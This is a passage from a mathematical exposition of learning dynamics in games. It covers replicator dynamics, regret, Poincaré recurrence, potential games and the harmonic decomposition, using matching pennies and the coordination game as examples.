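and (2x−1)(2y−1) is Row's expected payoff, the probability of a match minus the probability of a mismatch. A player who is winning therefore becomes less mixed, and a player who is losing becomes more mixed, at a rate of twice the payoff. The same calculation works for Column in both games.

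In matching pennies the two players' payoffs add up to zero, so one player's y(1−y) grows by the same factor as the other's x(1−x) shrinks, and the product x(1−x)y(1−y) stays constant.

This quantity is 1/16 at the centre and zero on the sides of the square. It falls steadily along any straight line from the centre to the edge, so it takes each value between 1/16 and zero exactly once on that line. The points with a given value therefore form a closed loop around the centre. The loop contains no rest points, so play keeps moving along it and returns exactly to its starting point.

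Suppose Row starts at 90% heads and Column at 50%. Column's probability of heads falls because Row is playing heads more than half the time, and Row's then falls in response. Play follows the arrows in the preference graph, passing through (½, 0.1), (0.1, ½) and (½, 0.9) before it returns to (0.9, ½). Solving the equations gives a time of about 8 units for this lap. Laps close to the centre take 2π, or about 6.3, and a lap on which Row's probability of heads peaks at 99.9% takes about 16.6, most of it spent near the corners. Play repeats the same lap in the same time, unlike in the hand-worked run of fictitious play.

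The paths in matching pennies are still closed loops when the stakes are uneven. Hofbauer gives a conserved quantity for any 2×2 game with a fully mixed equilibrium, and if the arrows form a cycle, the paths close around that equilibrium, wherever in the square it lies.

Changes to the learning rule can break the closed cycles. Maynard Smith used a version that divides each player's rate of change by that player's average payoff, after adding a constant to keep the payoff positive. The winning player, who is moving towards always playing one action, then moves more slowly than the losing player, who is moving back towards playing each action half the time. The product x(1−x)y(1−y) therefore rises, and play spirals in to the equilibrium. Hofbauer notes that for other multipliers, almost every path moves out to the boundary. In *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003) report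 that imitation can also make the mixed equilibrium of a cyclic 2×2 game stable, if people look at two or more others before copying one.

### Two basins in the coordination game

In the coordination game both players receive the same payoff, so x(1−x) and y(1−y) grow or shrink by the same factor and their ratio stays constant. This conserved quantity does not produce cycles, because the curves along which the ratio is constant are open. With u = x − ½ and v = y − ½, a ratio of K means that

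u² − Kv² = (1−K)/4,

which is a hyperbola for every K except 1. Each of its branches enters the square at a mismatched corner and leaves it at a matched one. When K = 1 the curve consists of the two diagonals of the square.

The direction of travel follows from the common payoff, (2x−1)(2y−1). Its rate of change is

4x(1−x)(2y−1)² + 4y(1−y)(2x−1)²,

which is never negative and is zero only at the five rest points. The payoff therefore keeps rising until play approaches a rest point, and play cannot return to an earlier state.

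Play goes to HH if the two probabilities of heads, x and y, add up to more than 1, and to TT if they add up to less. Suppose Row starts at 90% heads and Column at 20%, a total of 110%. Row's probability falls at first, because Column mostly shows tails, but Column's rises faster. Row's is down to about 83% when Column's passes 50%, and from then on both rise towards 100%. The expected payoff climbs from −0.48 towards 1.

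If x + y is exactly 1 and neither player is certain, Row leans towards heads as much as Column leans towards tails. The two probabilities approach one half together, and play converges to the centre. Fictitious play can similarly miss forever, but the starting points that lead to this fill whole regions rather than a single line. A small nudge off the line sends play to a pure equilibrium, so Papadimitriou and Piliouras doubt that the mixed equilibrium should be called an outcome of the game. They propose to count as outcomes the states to which play keeps returning even after small disturbances. By this definition, the coordination game has two outcomes, and every point of the square is an outcome in matching pennies.

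### Small displacements from the centre

Near the centre, x(1−x) and y(1−y) are close to ¼, and the equations become linear. In matching pennies they reduce to u′ = v and v′ = −u, and in the coordination game to u′ = v and v′ = u. The eigenvalues of a linear system are the numbers λ for which it has solutions proportional to e^(λt).

In matching pennies the eigenvalues are i and −i. Imaginary eigenvalues mean rotation with neither growth nor decay, which gives the lap time of 2π. In the coordination game the eigenvalues are 1 and −1. A displacement in which both players lean towards the same side grows like e^t, and one in which they lean equally towards opposite sides shrinks like e^(−t), so the rest point is a saddle.

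Hofbauer shows that the eigenvalues at a fully mixed equilibrium of any two-player game come in pairs, λ and −λ. Every direction in which play approaches the equilibrium therefore has a matching direction in which play leaves it, so the equilibrium cannot attract play from every side. It can be stable only if the eigenvalues are imaginary, and even then it may not be, because the linear equations ignore small terms that could turn a loop into a slow spiral. In matching pennies, the conserved quantity rules out such a spiral. In games with three strategies per player, Hofbauer finds that equilibria with imaginary eigenvalues are typically unstable, though play drifts away so slowly that only long simulations show it.

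### Why the averages converge

In matching pennies, the time average of play settles even though the last iterate never does. Dividing Row's equation by x(1−x) gives the rate of change of the log-odds ln(x/(1−x)), which is 4y − 2. The log-odds return to their starting value after a full lap, so 4y − 2 averages zero over the lap and Column's probability of heads averages exactly one half. If play stops partway through a lap, the average differs from one half by at most a fixed amount divided by the time played. The same argument with Column's log-odds gives Row's average. Payoffs also average zero over a lap, because ln(x(1−x)) returns to its starting value and Row's payoff is proportional to its rate of change.

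The argument works only if the log-odds stay bounded. Hofbauer and Sigmund describe a version of rock-paper-scissors, played within one population, in which the payoff is −1 for a loss but only 0.55 for a win. Play spirals out towards the edge, staying longer and longer near each pure strategy, and the time averages never converge. Instead, they approach the Shapley triangle, which surrounds the equilibrium. The best-reply dynamic, which is continuous-time fictitious play with time rescaled, converges to the same triangle. Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer (1995) compared the two processes in detail in *Fictitious play, Shapley polygons, and the replicator equation*. Hofbauer, Sorin and Viossat (2009) proved in *Time Average Replicator and Best-Reply Dynamics* that the time average of the replicator dynamic is a slightly perturbed solution of the best-reply dynamic.

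### Regret

A player's regret is the amount they would have gained by playing the best single strategy throughout, against the same moves by the opponent, instead of what they actually played. Under the replicator dynamic, the logarithm of a strategy's probability changes at a rate equal to its payoff minus the player's average. Adding this up from the start to time T gives

(total payoff from always playing heads) − (total payoff earned) = ln x(T) − ln x(0).

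Since x(T) is at most 1, the right-hand side is at most ln(1/x(0)), however long the game lasts and whatever the opponent does. The same holds for tails, so the regret of a player who starts at one half never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69. *A Geometric Decomposition of Finite Games* (Legacci, Mertikopoulos and Pradelski, 2024) gives the general bound for a player who starts with all strategies equally likely, which is the logarithm of the number of strategies.

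In a zero-sum game, the payoffs the two players earned cancel when their regrets are added. Dividing this sum by T gives the duality gap of the average strategies, which Robinson showed converges to zero in fictitious play. When the replicator dynamic starts from (0.9, ½) in matching pennies, the regrets are at most ln 10 and ln 2, so the gap is at most 3/T. In the hand-worked run of fictitious play, the gap shrank like 1.4/√t.

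Low regret guarantees less in other games. If every player's average regret goes to zero, the record of profiles played approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, which are probability distributions over profiles from which no player would gain by committing in advance to a single strategy. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, cite an example by Viossat and Zapechelnyuk in which such a distribution consists entirely of dominated strategies. They also stress that one cannot tell from regret whether a system settles or cycles. The bound of ln 2 applies to both matching pennies and the coordination game.

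### Follow-the-regularised-leader

The replicator dynamic belongs to a family of learning rules called follow-the-regularised-leader. Each player keeps a running score for every strategy, the total payoff it would have earned so far, and plays the mixed strategy that maximises

(expected score) − (penalty).

The penalty, or regulariser, is a convex function of the mixed strategy that is usually smallest when all strategies are equally likely. With this penalty, a small lead in the scores only shifts the probabilities towards the leading strategy, whereas a player without it would always choose the strategy with the highest score, as in fictitious play.

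If the penalty is the sum of p·ln p over the strategies' probabilities p, each strategy's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. This is the continuous-time version of multiplicative weights, an algorithm widely used in machine learning. Differentiating the probabilities with respect to time gives the replicator equation. The log-odds of heads equal the score of heads minus the score of tails.

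A penalty of half the sum of the squared probabilities gives the projection dynamic. Row's probability of heads is then one half plus half of heads' lead over tails, cut off at 0 and 1. In matching pennies near the centre, this gives u′ = 2v and v′ = −2u, so play moves in exact circles and completes a lap in π units of time. If the circle is too large to fit in the square, a player's probability stays at 0 or 1 for part of each lap. In the coordination game, the projection dynamic gives u′ = 2v and v′ = 2u, and play reaches a pure equilibrium in finite time, whereas the replicator dynamic only approaches it.

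Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove that if a player starts with equal scores and follows any rule in this family, the player's regret stays below a constant that depends only on the penalty.

### Recurrence in larger zero-sum games

With more than two strategies per player, a conserved quantity no longer forces play into a loop. Two players with three strategies each have four independent probabilities between them, so fixing one quantity leaves a three-dimensional surface on which play can move. In 2002, Sato, Akiyama and Farmer found chaotic paths in two-player rock-paper-scissors.

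A weaker form of cycling, called Poincaré recurrence, still occurs. A process is Poincaré recurrent if almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. "Almost every" means that the exceptional starting points have zero volume. Piliouras and Shamma proved in 2014 that the replicator dynamic is Poincaré recurrent in every two-player zero-sum game with a fully mixed equilibrium, in which both players use all their strategies. Mertikopoulos and colleagues extended the result to all follow-the-regularised-leader rules, even when the two players use different penalties.

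Both proofs rest on a theorem that Henri Poincaré developed while studying the motion of three bodies under gravity. It applies to any process that preserves volume and keeps every path within bounds. In such a process, almost every point in a small blob of starting points later returns to the blob. The blob's images after one unit of time, two units, three and so on all have the same volume and lie within a bounded region, so some of them must overlap. If the images at times 3 and 10 overlap, running the process backwards for 3 units shows that the original blob overlaps its own image at time 7. The same argument applies to the set of points in the blob that never return to it. If that set's images overlapped, some of its points would return, so the images can't overlap and the set must have zero volume.

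To prove that volume stays the same, Mertikopoulos and colleagues describe the state by the differences between the scores. In matching pennies these are Row's lead for heads and Column's lead for heads, which we can plot as horizontal and vertical coordinates. Row's lead changes at the rate 4y − 2, which depends only on Column, so all points at the same height move sideways at the same speed. This slants a region without changing its area. Column's lead likewise changes at a rate that depends only on Row, so all points on the same vertical line move up or down together. The same reasoning works with more strategies, because the payoff of a player's strategy does not depend on that player's own probabilities. The formal proof uses Liouville's formula, which relates the change in a region's volume to the flow through it.

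None of this depends on matching pennies being zero-sum. The coordination game also preserves area in the same coordinates. A blob at the centre stretches along one diagonal by the same factor as it shrinks along the other. Hofbauer and Sigmund note that, as a result, no two-player game has an attractor among the states where every strategy has positive probability. A rest point attracts all nearby play only if it is a strict pure equilibrium. HH and TT can attract play without any loss of volume because they are infinitely far away when measured in leads.

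The two games differ in whether the paths are bounded. *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann* (Boone and Piliouras, 2019) describes the conserved quantity of zero-sum games as the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the equilibrium to the current state, which measures how far apart the two probability distributions are. Each player's part of the divergence changes at a rate equal to the player's current payoff minus the payoff the equilibrium strategy would earn against the opponent's current play. In a zero-sum game, the two current payoffs sum to zero. If the equilibrium is fully mixed, every strategy earns exactly the value of the game against it, so the two equilibrium-strategy payoffs also sum to zero and the divergence stays constant. In matching pennies the divergence is −½ ln(16x(1−x)y(1−y)), which rewrites the conserved product.

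The divergence would become infinite if the probability of any strategy in the equilibrium fell to zero. Since the divergence stays constant in matching pennies, all the probabilities stay away from zero and the leads stay bounded, so Poincaré's theorem applies. The theorem does not apply to the coordination game, because the leads there grow without limit.

If a zero-sum game has no fully mixed equilibrium, the strategies that appear in no equilibrium die out. Suppose Column had a third option in matching pennies, to forfeit two pennies. The probability of forfeiting would shrink to zero, and play would approach the square of the original game, where it would keep cycling. According to Mertikopoulos and colleagues, play converges to a single point only if the game has a unique equilibrium and that equilibrium is pure.

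Boone and Piliouras fill a gap in the earlier theorem. When members of one population play rock-paper-scissors against each other, the two sides always have the same mixed strategy. Such states have zero volume among all the states of the two-player game, so the earlier theorem, which covers almost every starting state, need not hold for them. Boone and Piliouras prove that a single population is recurrent in a zero-sum game exactly when the game has a fully mixed equilibrium.

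Recurrence also extends to networks in which each player is in several zero-sum games at once. Mertikopoulos and colleagues plot three players who each play matching pennies with the other two, and the paths circle a line of equilibria. *Evolutionary Game Theory Squared* (2020) covers networks that become zero-sum only after rescaling the players' payoffs, and its results also apply to games whose payoffs change as the players adapt. The time averages of strategies and payoffs still converge to their equilibrium values. Legacci and colleagues prove recurrence for harmonic games, a class that contains matching pennies but not every zero-sum game. These results all assume continuous time, and they fail for multiplicative weights with a fixed step size, which pushes play in matching pennies away from equilibrium.

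## Potential games, 1996, and what the coordination game stands for

In the coordination game both players earn the same amount in every cell, so a player who corrects a mismatch raises the payoff for both. With only four cells, these improvements soon run out when players take turns. The same argument works when the players' payoffs differ, as long as each combination of strategies can be assigned a number that rises with every improving move. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley defined a class of games by this property in *Potential Games* (1996).

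### Exact, weighted and ordinal potentials

A potential is a function P that assigns a number to every strategy profile. Monderer and Shapley's definitions differ in how closely a change in P must match the change in a player's payoff when only that player changes strategy.

- With an exact potential, the mover's payoff changes by exactly as much as P.
- With a weighted potential, the mover's payoff changes by w times as much as P, where w is a positive number that is fixed for each player.
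- With an ordinal potential, P rises whenever the mover's payoff rises, and only then.

An exact potential is a weighted potential with all weights equal to 1, and every weighted potential is also an ordinal potential. "Potential game" without an adjective usually means a game with an exact potential.

The common payoff of the coordination game, which is 1 at HH and TT and −1 at HT and TH, is an exact potential. Adding the same constant to every cell gives another exact potential, because only differences between cells matter.

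Games with conflicting interests can have a potential too. Suppose that in a Prisoner's Dilemma each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. A player who switches to defection always gains 1, so the number of defectors is an exact potential. It is highest when both defect, which is also when the players' total payoff is lowest.

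In 1973 Robert Rosenthal introduced congestion games, an important family of potential games, before the name "potential game" existed. Players in a congestion game choose among facilities such as roads, and the payoff from a facility depends only on how many players use it. Let S(m) be the payoff from a facility with m users. If n players use it, it contributes S(1) + S(2) + … + S(n) to the potential, as though the users had arrived one at a time and each had collected the payoff on arrival. A player who switches facilities removes the last term from the old facility's sum and adds a new last term to the new facility's sum, so the potential changes by exactly as much as that player's own payoff.

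The coordination game is a congestion game in which the two drivers benefit from choosing the same side of the road. A driver who uses a side alone gets −1, and if both use the same side, each gets 1. Rosenthal's potential is −1 + 1 = 0 if the drivers choose the same side and −1 − 1 = −2 if they don't. In both cases, the potential equals the drivers' common payoff minus one.

### The four-cycle test

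The test for whether a 2×2 game has an exact potential is to go once around the square and add up the payoff change of the player who moves at each step, even if that player would not want to make the move.

| Step | Mover | Coordination game | Matching pennies |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH to HT | Column | −2 | +2 |
| HT to TT | Row | +2 | +2 |
| TT to TH | Column | −2 | +2 |
| TH to HH | Row | +2 | +2 |
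| Sum | | 0 | 8 |

After a full lap P is back at its starting value, so a game with an exact potential must have a sum of zero. Matching pennies therefore has no exact potential. Conversely, if the sum is zero, the two routes from HH to TT give the same total change, so we can set P to zero at HH and find its value at every other corner by adding up the changes along the way.

Szabó, Borsos and Szombati (2019), in *Games, graphs and Kirchhoff laws*, give a quicker way to find the four-cycle sum, which is to multiply each of the game's eight payoffs by the payoff in the same position in matching pennies and add the products. The sum is eight for matching pennies, because each payoff multiplied by itself is one, and zero for the coordination game, because Row's four ones cancel Column's four minus ones. They build every 2×2 game from eight elementary games, of which only matching pennies prevents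 a potential. The split of larger games into potential and harmonic parts rests on a similar idea. They also note that symmetric 2×2 games, in which the players swap payoffs when they swap strategies, always have a four-cycle sum of zero because each of Row's steps cancels one of Column's.

A larger table contains many loops, but checking its 2×2 subgames is enough. A subgame here consists of the four cells where two rows cross two columns. Suppose the sum is zero for all of them, and define P at row i and column j as

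If a two-player game has an exact potential, we can set it to zero at row 1, column 1. The potential at row i, column j is then Row's gain from moving from row 1 to row i in column 1, plus Column's gain from moving from column 1 to column j in row i.

P then matches Column's payoff changes by construction. Row's move from row i to row k in column j is one side of the four-move cycle through rows i and k and columns 1 and j. The four payoff changes around this cycle add up to zero, so the other three determine Row's gain in column j, which equals P(k, j) − P(i, j).

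Not all of these checks are independent. A lap round a 2×3 block is the sum of laps round two neighbouring 2×2 blocks, because the two laps cancel along the shared side, which they cross in opposite directions. Szabó and colleagues use the method engineers use for electrical circuits to show that (n−1)(m−1) laps are enough for an n×m game. In a 10×10 game, that means checking 81 of the 2,025 subgames.

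A game has no exact potential if the switching players' gains fail to sum to zero around even one closed cycle of single-player switches. Rock-paper-scissors, where a win pays 1 and a loss −1, has such a cycle. Start with Row playing rock and Column playing scissors. Column gains 2 by switching to paper, Row gains 2 by switching to scissors, Column gains 1 by switching to scissors for a draw, and Row gains 1 by going back to rock. The gains sum to 6, so the game has no exact potential. It has no ordinal potential either, because every switch is an improvement, so the potential would have to rise four times and end where it began.

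### Why improving moves run out

An improvement path is a sequence of profiles in which one player at a time changes strategy and gains by it. If the game has a potential of any of the three kinds, P rises at every step, so no profile can occur twice. A path in a 10×10 game can therefore have at most 99 steps. When a path can't be extended, no player can gain by changing strategy alone, so its last profile is a pure Nash equilibrium. Every finite potential game therefore has at least one. The players don't have to find their best replies, and they can move in any order as long as they move one at a time.

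Monderer and Shapley called this the finite improvement property. In a game without ties, it means that the preference graph has no cycles, because players could follow a cycle of arrows forever. Biggar and Shames point out that such games are exactly those with an ordinal potential. The argument above shows that a game with an ordinal potential has no cycles. For the converse, take a graph without cycles, count the profiles that can be reached from each profile by following arrows, and let P be minus this count. If an arrow runs from profile a to profile b, then a can reach b and everything b can reach. Since b can't reach itself, it has a lower count than a and so a higher P. In the coordination game, this gives 0 at HH and TT and −2 at the mismatches, the same numbers as Rosenthal's formula.

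With ties, the condition is slightly weaker: cycles may exist if every step in them is a tie.

Matching pennies is the only 2×2 graph with a cycle, so seven out of eight 2×2 games with independently drawn payoffs have an ordinal potential. Almost none has an exact potential, which requires the four-cycle sum to be zero.

### Fictitious play in games with a potential

Monderer and Shapley (1996), in *Fictitious play property for games with identical interests*, proved that the averages of fictitious play approach the set of equilibria in every game with identical interests, for any number of players. A game has identical interests, in their sense, if it has the same best responses to all mixed strategies as some game in which every player receives the same payoff. This includes every game with an exact or weighted potential P, since P can serve as the common payoff.

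The reason is easiest to see with two players in continuous time. Let U be the expected common payoff when both players use their average strategies so far. At time t, each average moves towards the current best response at a rate proportional to 1/t. U therefore rises at the rate G/t, where G is the sum of what each player could gain by switching from their average strategy to a best response. G is zero only at an equilibrium. If G stayed above some positive level g, U would rise by at least g·ln 2 every time t doubled and would eventually exceed the highest payoff in the table. G also can't keep falling and returning to g, because G changes slowly and each return would add another fixed amount to U. So G converges to zero. In a zero-sum game, G is the duality gap that Robinson studied, but the players have no common payoff that rises during play.

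The argument does not extend to ordinal potentials. An ordinal potential rises exactly when a player who changes strategy alone gets a higher payoff, but its expected value need not rise when players respond to mixtures. Monderer and Shapley conjectured that fictitious play still converges in these games, while Monderer and Sela doubted it. In *Two More Classes of Games with the Fictitious Play Property* (2004, journal version 2007), Berger proved that continuous-time fictitious play converges in all two-player games with an ordinal potential and no ties.

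Under the improvement principle, a player who switches moves to a better reply to the opponent's old strategy. Berger's proof adds that the new strategy must also be a better reply to the opponent's next strategy. In continuous time, a player switches when the old and new strategies are equally good against the opponent's average, and would immediately switch back if the new one were not the better reply to what the opponent plays next. Even when both players switch at once, a path of two arrows therefore joins the old profile to the new one. If fictitious play switched forever, it would have to return to some profile and complete a cycle of arrows, which is impossible in a game with an ordinal potential. In the coordination game, Berger's condition excludes a jump from HT to TH, because tails is Row's better reply to Column's old tails but not to Column's new heads.

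When play proceeds in rounds, players can overshoot the point of indifference, and the jump from HT to TH does occur. The 2007 proof for Brown's alternating version also covers ordinal potential games without ties. Berger conjectured, but did not prove, that the averages also converge in these games when the players move simultaneously, apart from exceptional cases.

The best-response graph can't replace the preference graph in this result. Biggar and Shames cite a game that Dean Foster and Peyton Young published in 1998, whose best-response graph has no cycles. Fictitious play in that game still keeps following a cycle of the preference graph, and no step in the cycle leads to a best response.

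### Strategic equivalence

The payoffs of plus and minus 1 in the two example games were chosen for convenience, and many other tables give the players the same incentives. Multiplying all of a player's payoffs by a positive number doesn't change that player's incentives, and neither does adding an amount that depends only on the opponent's choice. For example, if a bystander paid Column a pound every time Row showed heads, Column would have no new reason to prefer either side of the coin.

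Two games are strategically equivalent if each player ranks their own mixed strategies in the same order in both games, whatever mixed strategy the opponent uses. Biggar and Shames trace the notion to Moulin and Vial's *Strategically zero-sum games* (1978). The two changes above always produce an equivalent game. Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010), in *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, allow only the second change, so payoff differences must be the same in both games. Here both changes are allowed.

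Strategically equivalent games have the same best responses, the same Nash equilibria and the same runs of fictitious play. In the replicator dynamic, multiplying a player's payoffs changes only how fast that player adjusts relative to the other. But the players' total payoffs can be very different. The Prisoner's Dilemma above is strategically equivalent to a game in which each player's payoff is the number of defectors, and in that game mutual defection is the best outcome for both.

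A game is strategically zero-sum if it is strategically equivalent to a zero-sum game. Moulin and Vial prove that these are exactly the games in which no scheme, from a broad class where a referee coordinates the players' choices, can improve on an equilibrium where the players use all their strategies. The coordination game is not strategically zero-sum, because a referee can improve on its mixed equilibrium, in which each player earns zero on average. If the referee tossed a coin and told both players which side to show, each would earn 1 and neither would have a reason to disobey.

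### Rescaling any 2×2 game

Four numbers describe the incentives in a 2×2 game. Let a be what Row gains by matching instead of mismatching when Column shows heads, and b the same when Column shows tails. Let c and d be what Column gains by matching when Row shows heads and tails. A negative number means that the player prefers to mismatch. Going round the square from HH as before, the four-cycle sum is

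−c + b − d + a = (a + b) − (c + d).

In a game with the coordination graph, all four numbers are positive. Multiplying Row's payoffs by w₁ and Column's by w₂ turns the sum into w₁(a + b) − w₂(c + d), which is zero if

w₁(a + b) = w₂(c + d).

Positive weights that satisfy this always exist, for example w₁ = 1 and w₂ = (a + b)/(c + d). Every game with the coordination graph is therefore strategically equivalent to an exact potential game. It is also equivalent to a game in which both players receive P, because each player's rescaled payoff differs from P by an amount that depends only on the opponent's choice.

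In a game with the matching pennies graph where Row is the matcher, a and b are positive and c and d are negative. The sum is therefore positive for any weights, so rescaling can't produce a potential. Reflecting Column makes c and d positive and gives the coordination graph. With suitable weights, the reflected game is equivalent to one in which both players receive P. Undoing the reflection shows that the original game is equivalent to a zero-sum game in which Row receives P and Column receives −P.

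For example, let Row get 3 for a match on heads and 1 for a match on tails, while Column gets 1 for any mismatch:

| | Column: heads | Column: tails |
|---|---|---|
| Row: heads | 3, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Row: tails | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

The payoffs add up to 3 in one cell and 1 in the others. Here a + b = 4 and c + d = −2, so Column's payoffs need doubling. Next, subtract 1 from Row's payoffs when Column shows heads. Finally, subtract 2 from Column's payoffs when Row shows heads and 1 when Row shows tails:

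| | Column: heads | Column: tails |
|---|---|---|
| Row: heads | 2, −2 | 0, 0 |
| Row: tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

This game is zero-sum. In both tables, the only equilibrium is for Row to show heads half the time and Column a quarter of the time.

Robinson's theorem therefore applies to every game with the matching pennies graph, even though few of them are zero-sum as written. Biggar and Shames use this to explain Miyasawa's theorem for 2×2 games without ties. Games with the matching pennies graph are always strategically zero-sum, games with the coordination graph always have a potential, and the rest are dominance-solvable. Fictitious play converges in all three cases, but for a different reason in each.

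### In what sense the two games are prototypes

Biggar and Shames call matching pennies and coordination the prototypical zero-sum and potential games. Every 2×2 game without ties or dominated strategies is equivalent either to a game with opposed interests or to one with common interests, and the arrows alone determine which.

The signs of a + b and c + d explain this. Column gains c from heads when Row shows heads, and −d when Row shows tails, so Column's preference for heads strengthens by c + d when Row switches from tails to heads. Likewise, a + b measures how Row's preference changes with Column's choice. If the two sums have the same sign, weights can make them equal and the game has a weighted potential. If they have opposite signs, the game is strategically zero-sum. When neither player has a dominated strategy, each player's two arrows point in opposite directions, so both signs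 can be read from the arrows.

The same signs govern the replicator dynamic near an equilibrium where Row shows heads with probability x and Column with probability y, both strictly between 0 and 1. The eigenvalues there satisfy

λ² = x(1−x) · y(1−y) · (a + b)(c + d).

If the product of the two sums is positive, the equilibrium is a saddle, as in the coordination game. If it is negative, play rotates around the equilibrium, as in matching pennies.

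Once a player has a dominated strategy, the arrows no longer determine the game's class. Let Row gain 1 from any match, and let Column always prefer heads, by 3 when Row shows heads and by 1 when Row shows tails. Then c + d = 3 − 1 = 2 = a + b, so the game has an exact potential. Swapping Column's two gains makes c + d = −2 and the game strategically zero-sum. If Column gains the same amount in both cases, c + d is zero and the game belongs to neither class; it would belong to both only if a + b were also zero. All three games have the same arrows, and best responses lead to HH in each.

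The link between arrows and payoffs fails in larger tables for another reason. A 2×3 game has two independent four-cycle sums but only one ratio of weights to adjust, and a ratio that makes one sum zero generally leaves the other nonzero. Berger notes that games with a weighted potential therefore have zero volume among all games of this size or larger, while those with an ordinal potential fill whole regions.

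## Splitting a game into potential and harmonic parts, from 2011

A randomly drawn game larger than 2×2 almost never has a weighted potential or is strategically zero-sum. In a 2011 paper in *Mathematics of Operations Research*, Candogan and colleagues therefore split each game into parts instead of sorting games into classes. They write every finite game as the sum of three simpler ones: a non-strategic game, in which no player has a reason to prefer one strategy to another; a potential game; and a harmonic game, which accounts for the cycles. Matching pennies has only a harmonic part, and the coordination game has only a potential part.

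### Payoff differences as a flow

Each arrow in the preference graph can be labeled with the amount the player gains by moving along it. Candogan and colleagues treat these gains as a flow between profiles. In matching pennies, 2 units flow along each side of the square, all in the same direction around it, so 2 units flow into every profile and 2 flow out. In the coordination game, 2 units also flow along each side, but from the mismatched profiles to the matched ones, so 4 units flow into each of HH and TT and none flow out.

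The flow leaves out payoff differences that no player can act on. In the battle of the sexes, two people want to spend an evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other football:

| | Column: opera | Column: football |
|---|---|---|
| Row: opera | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Row: football | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

If Row got an extra 1 whenever Column chose the opera, the flow would stay the same, and so would the equilibria.

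When a game has a potential, the flow along each link equals the rise in the potential from one end to the other, so the flow adds up to zero round any closed circuit. In matching pennies the flow balances at every profile, with as much going in as coming out. By the Helmholtz decomposition theorem, every flow on a graph is the sum of a potential flow, a balanced flow round long loops and a circulation round triangles. A triangle in the preference graph consists of three strategies of one player against fixed choices by the others. That player's gains round the triangle always cancel, so the triangular part is zero in every game.

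### Computing the three parts

The potential part is the flow of a function P on the profiles, chosen so that its net inflow at every profile matches that of the game's own flow. This gives one equation per profile. If two functions solved these equations, the flow of their difference would have no net inflow anywhere, so the difference at each profile would equal its average over the neighbouring profiles. Where the difference was largest, all the neighbours would have to share its value, and so would their neighbours, until the whole table had it. P is therefore unique up to a constant. Subtracting its flow from the game's flow leaves a balanced flow, the harmonic part.

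On a square, a balanced flow must be equal on all four sides. The potential part adds nothing to the four-cycle sum, so the harmonic flow along each side is a quarter of that sum. In matching pennies the sum is 8, so the harmonic flow is 2 on each side, which is the game's entire flow. In the coordination game the sum is zero, so there is no harmonic part.

The non-strategic part consists of averages. For each choice by the opponent, it pays a player the average of what the player's own strategies would earn. The zero-sum game from the end of the last section, in which Row gets 2 for matching on heads and 1 for matching on tails, splits as follows, with Row's payoff first:

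| Profile | Whole game | Non-strategic part | Potential part | Harmonic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 2, −2 | ½, −1 | ½, 0 | 1, −1 |
| HT | 0, 0 | ½, −1 | ½, 0 | −1, 1 |
| TT | 1, −1 | ½, 0 | −½, 0 | 1, −1 |
| TH | −1, 1 | ½, 0 | −½, 0 | −1, 1 |

The gains going round the square from HH are 2, 1, 2 and 3, which add up to 8. The harmonic flow is therefore 2 on each side, and the remainder is 0, −1, 0 and 1. The remainder is the flow of a game in which Row gains 1 by choosing heads and Column has no preference. The original game is therefore matching pennies plus an incentive of 1 for Row to choose heads, plus payoffs that don't depend on the recipient's own choice.

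In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the last section, the non-strategic part pays each player 3.5 if the other cooperates and 0.5 if the other defects. The potential part pays a player ½ for defecting and −½ for cooperating, and there is no harmonic part. Mutual defection is worse for both players than mutual cooperation only because of the non-strategic part. Candogan and colleagues prove that in any game, changing only the non-strategic part can make the Nash equilibria the same as the profiles where no player can do better without another doing worse.

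### Zero-sum games that are not harmonic

The game in the table above is zero-sum but not harmonic. Candogan and colleagues prove that every harmonic game has an equilibrium in which all players randomise evenly over their strategies. But in the table's game, Column plays heads only a quarter of the time in equilibrium.

Some zero-sum games have no harmonic part. Suppose each of two players can raise a hand, and raising a hand takes a pound from the other player. Each player always gains a pound by raising a hand, so the number of raised hands is an exact potential. A harmonic game can't work like this because its flow is balanced. A pure equilibrium has no outflow, so it can have no inflow either, and every player there must be indifferent between all their strategies.

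*Priority Coordination Games* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas that explain the difference between zero-sum and harmonic games when every player has the same number of strategies. Once the non-strategic part is removed, each payoff is the sum of an own effect and an interaction. The own effect is how well a strategy does on average against an opponent who randomises evenly, and the interaction is the rest. In a two-player game, the harmonic part is the component of the interactions in which the players' interests are opposed. The potential part consists of the own effects and the component in which their interests agree.

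A zero-sum game therefore has a potential part whenever one strategy does better on average than another against an opponent who randomises evenly. Against such an opponent, heads and tails do equally well in matching pennies, as do the three strategies in rock-paper-scissors. The hand-raising game consists only of own effects.

A weighted definition of harmonic games includes more zero-sum games. *No-Regret Learning in Harmonic Games* (Legacci, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2024) adapts it from a more general definition by Abdou and co-authors. Each strategy gets a positive weight, and each gain from switching strategies is multiplied by the weight of the strategy the player gives up. The weighted gains at a profile must sum to zero. With equal weights, this is the definition of Candogan and colleagues.

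Every two-player zero-sum game with a fully mixed equilibrium is harmonic in the weighted sense, with the equilibrium probabilities as weights. If v is Row's expected payoff in equilibrium, Row's equilibrium mixture earns v against every strategy of Column, so Row's weighted gain from being at a profile is Row's payoff there minus v. Column's weighted gain is likewise Column's payoff plus v. The two payoffs add up to zero, so the gains cancel. In the game in the table, the weights are a half for each of Row's strategies, a quarter for Column's heads and three quarters for Column's tails.

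### From matching pennies to coordination

A family of 2×2 games connects the two examples. Let m be 1 if the coins match and −1 if they don't. Row's payoff is (α + β)m and Column's is (α − β)m, where α and β are positive. Setting α to 0 and β to 1 would give matching pennies, and swapping those values would give the coordination game.

The moving player's gains around the square, starting from HH, are −2(α − β), 2(α + β), −2(α − β) and 2(α + β), which add up to 8β. The harmonic flow is therefore 2β on each side, whatever α is. Subtracting this from the gains leaves −2α, 2α, −2α and 2α, the flow of a game in which both players receive αm. The harmonic part is matching pennies with stakes of β, and the potential part is the coordination game with payoffs of ±α.

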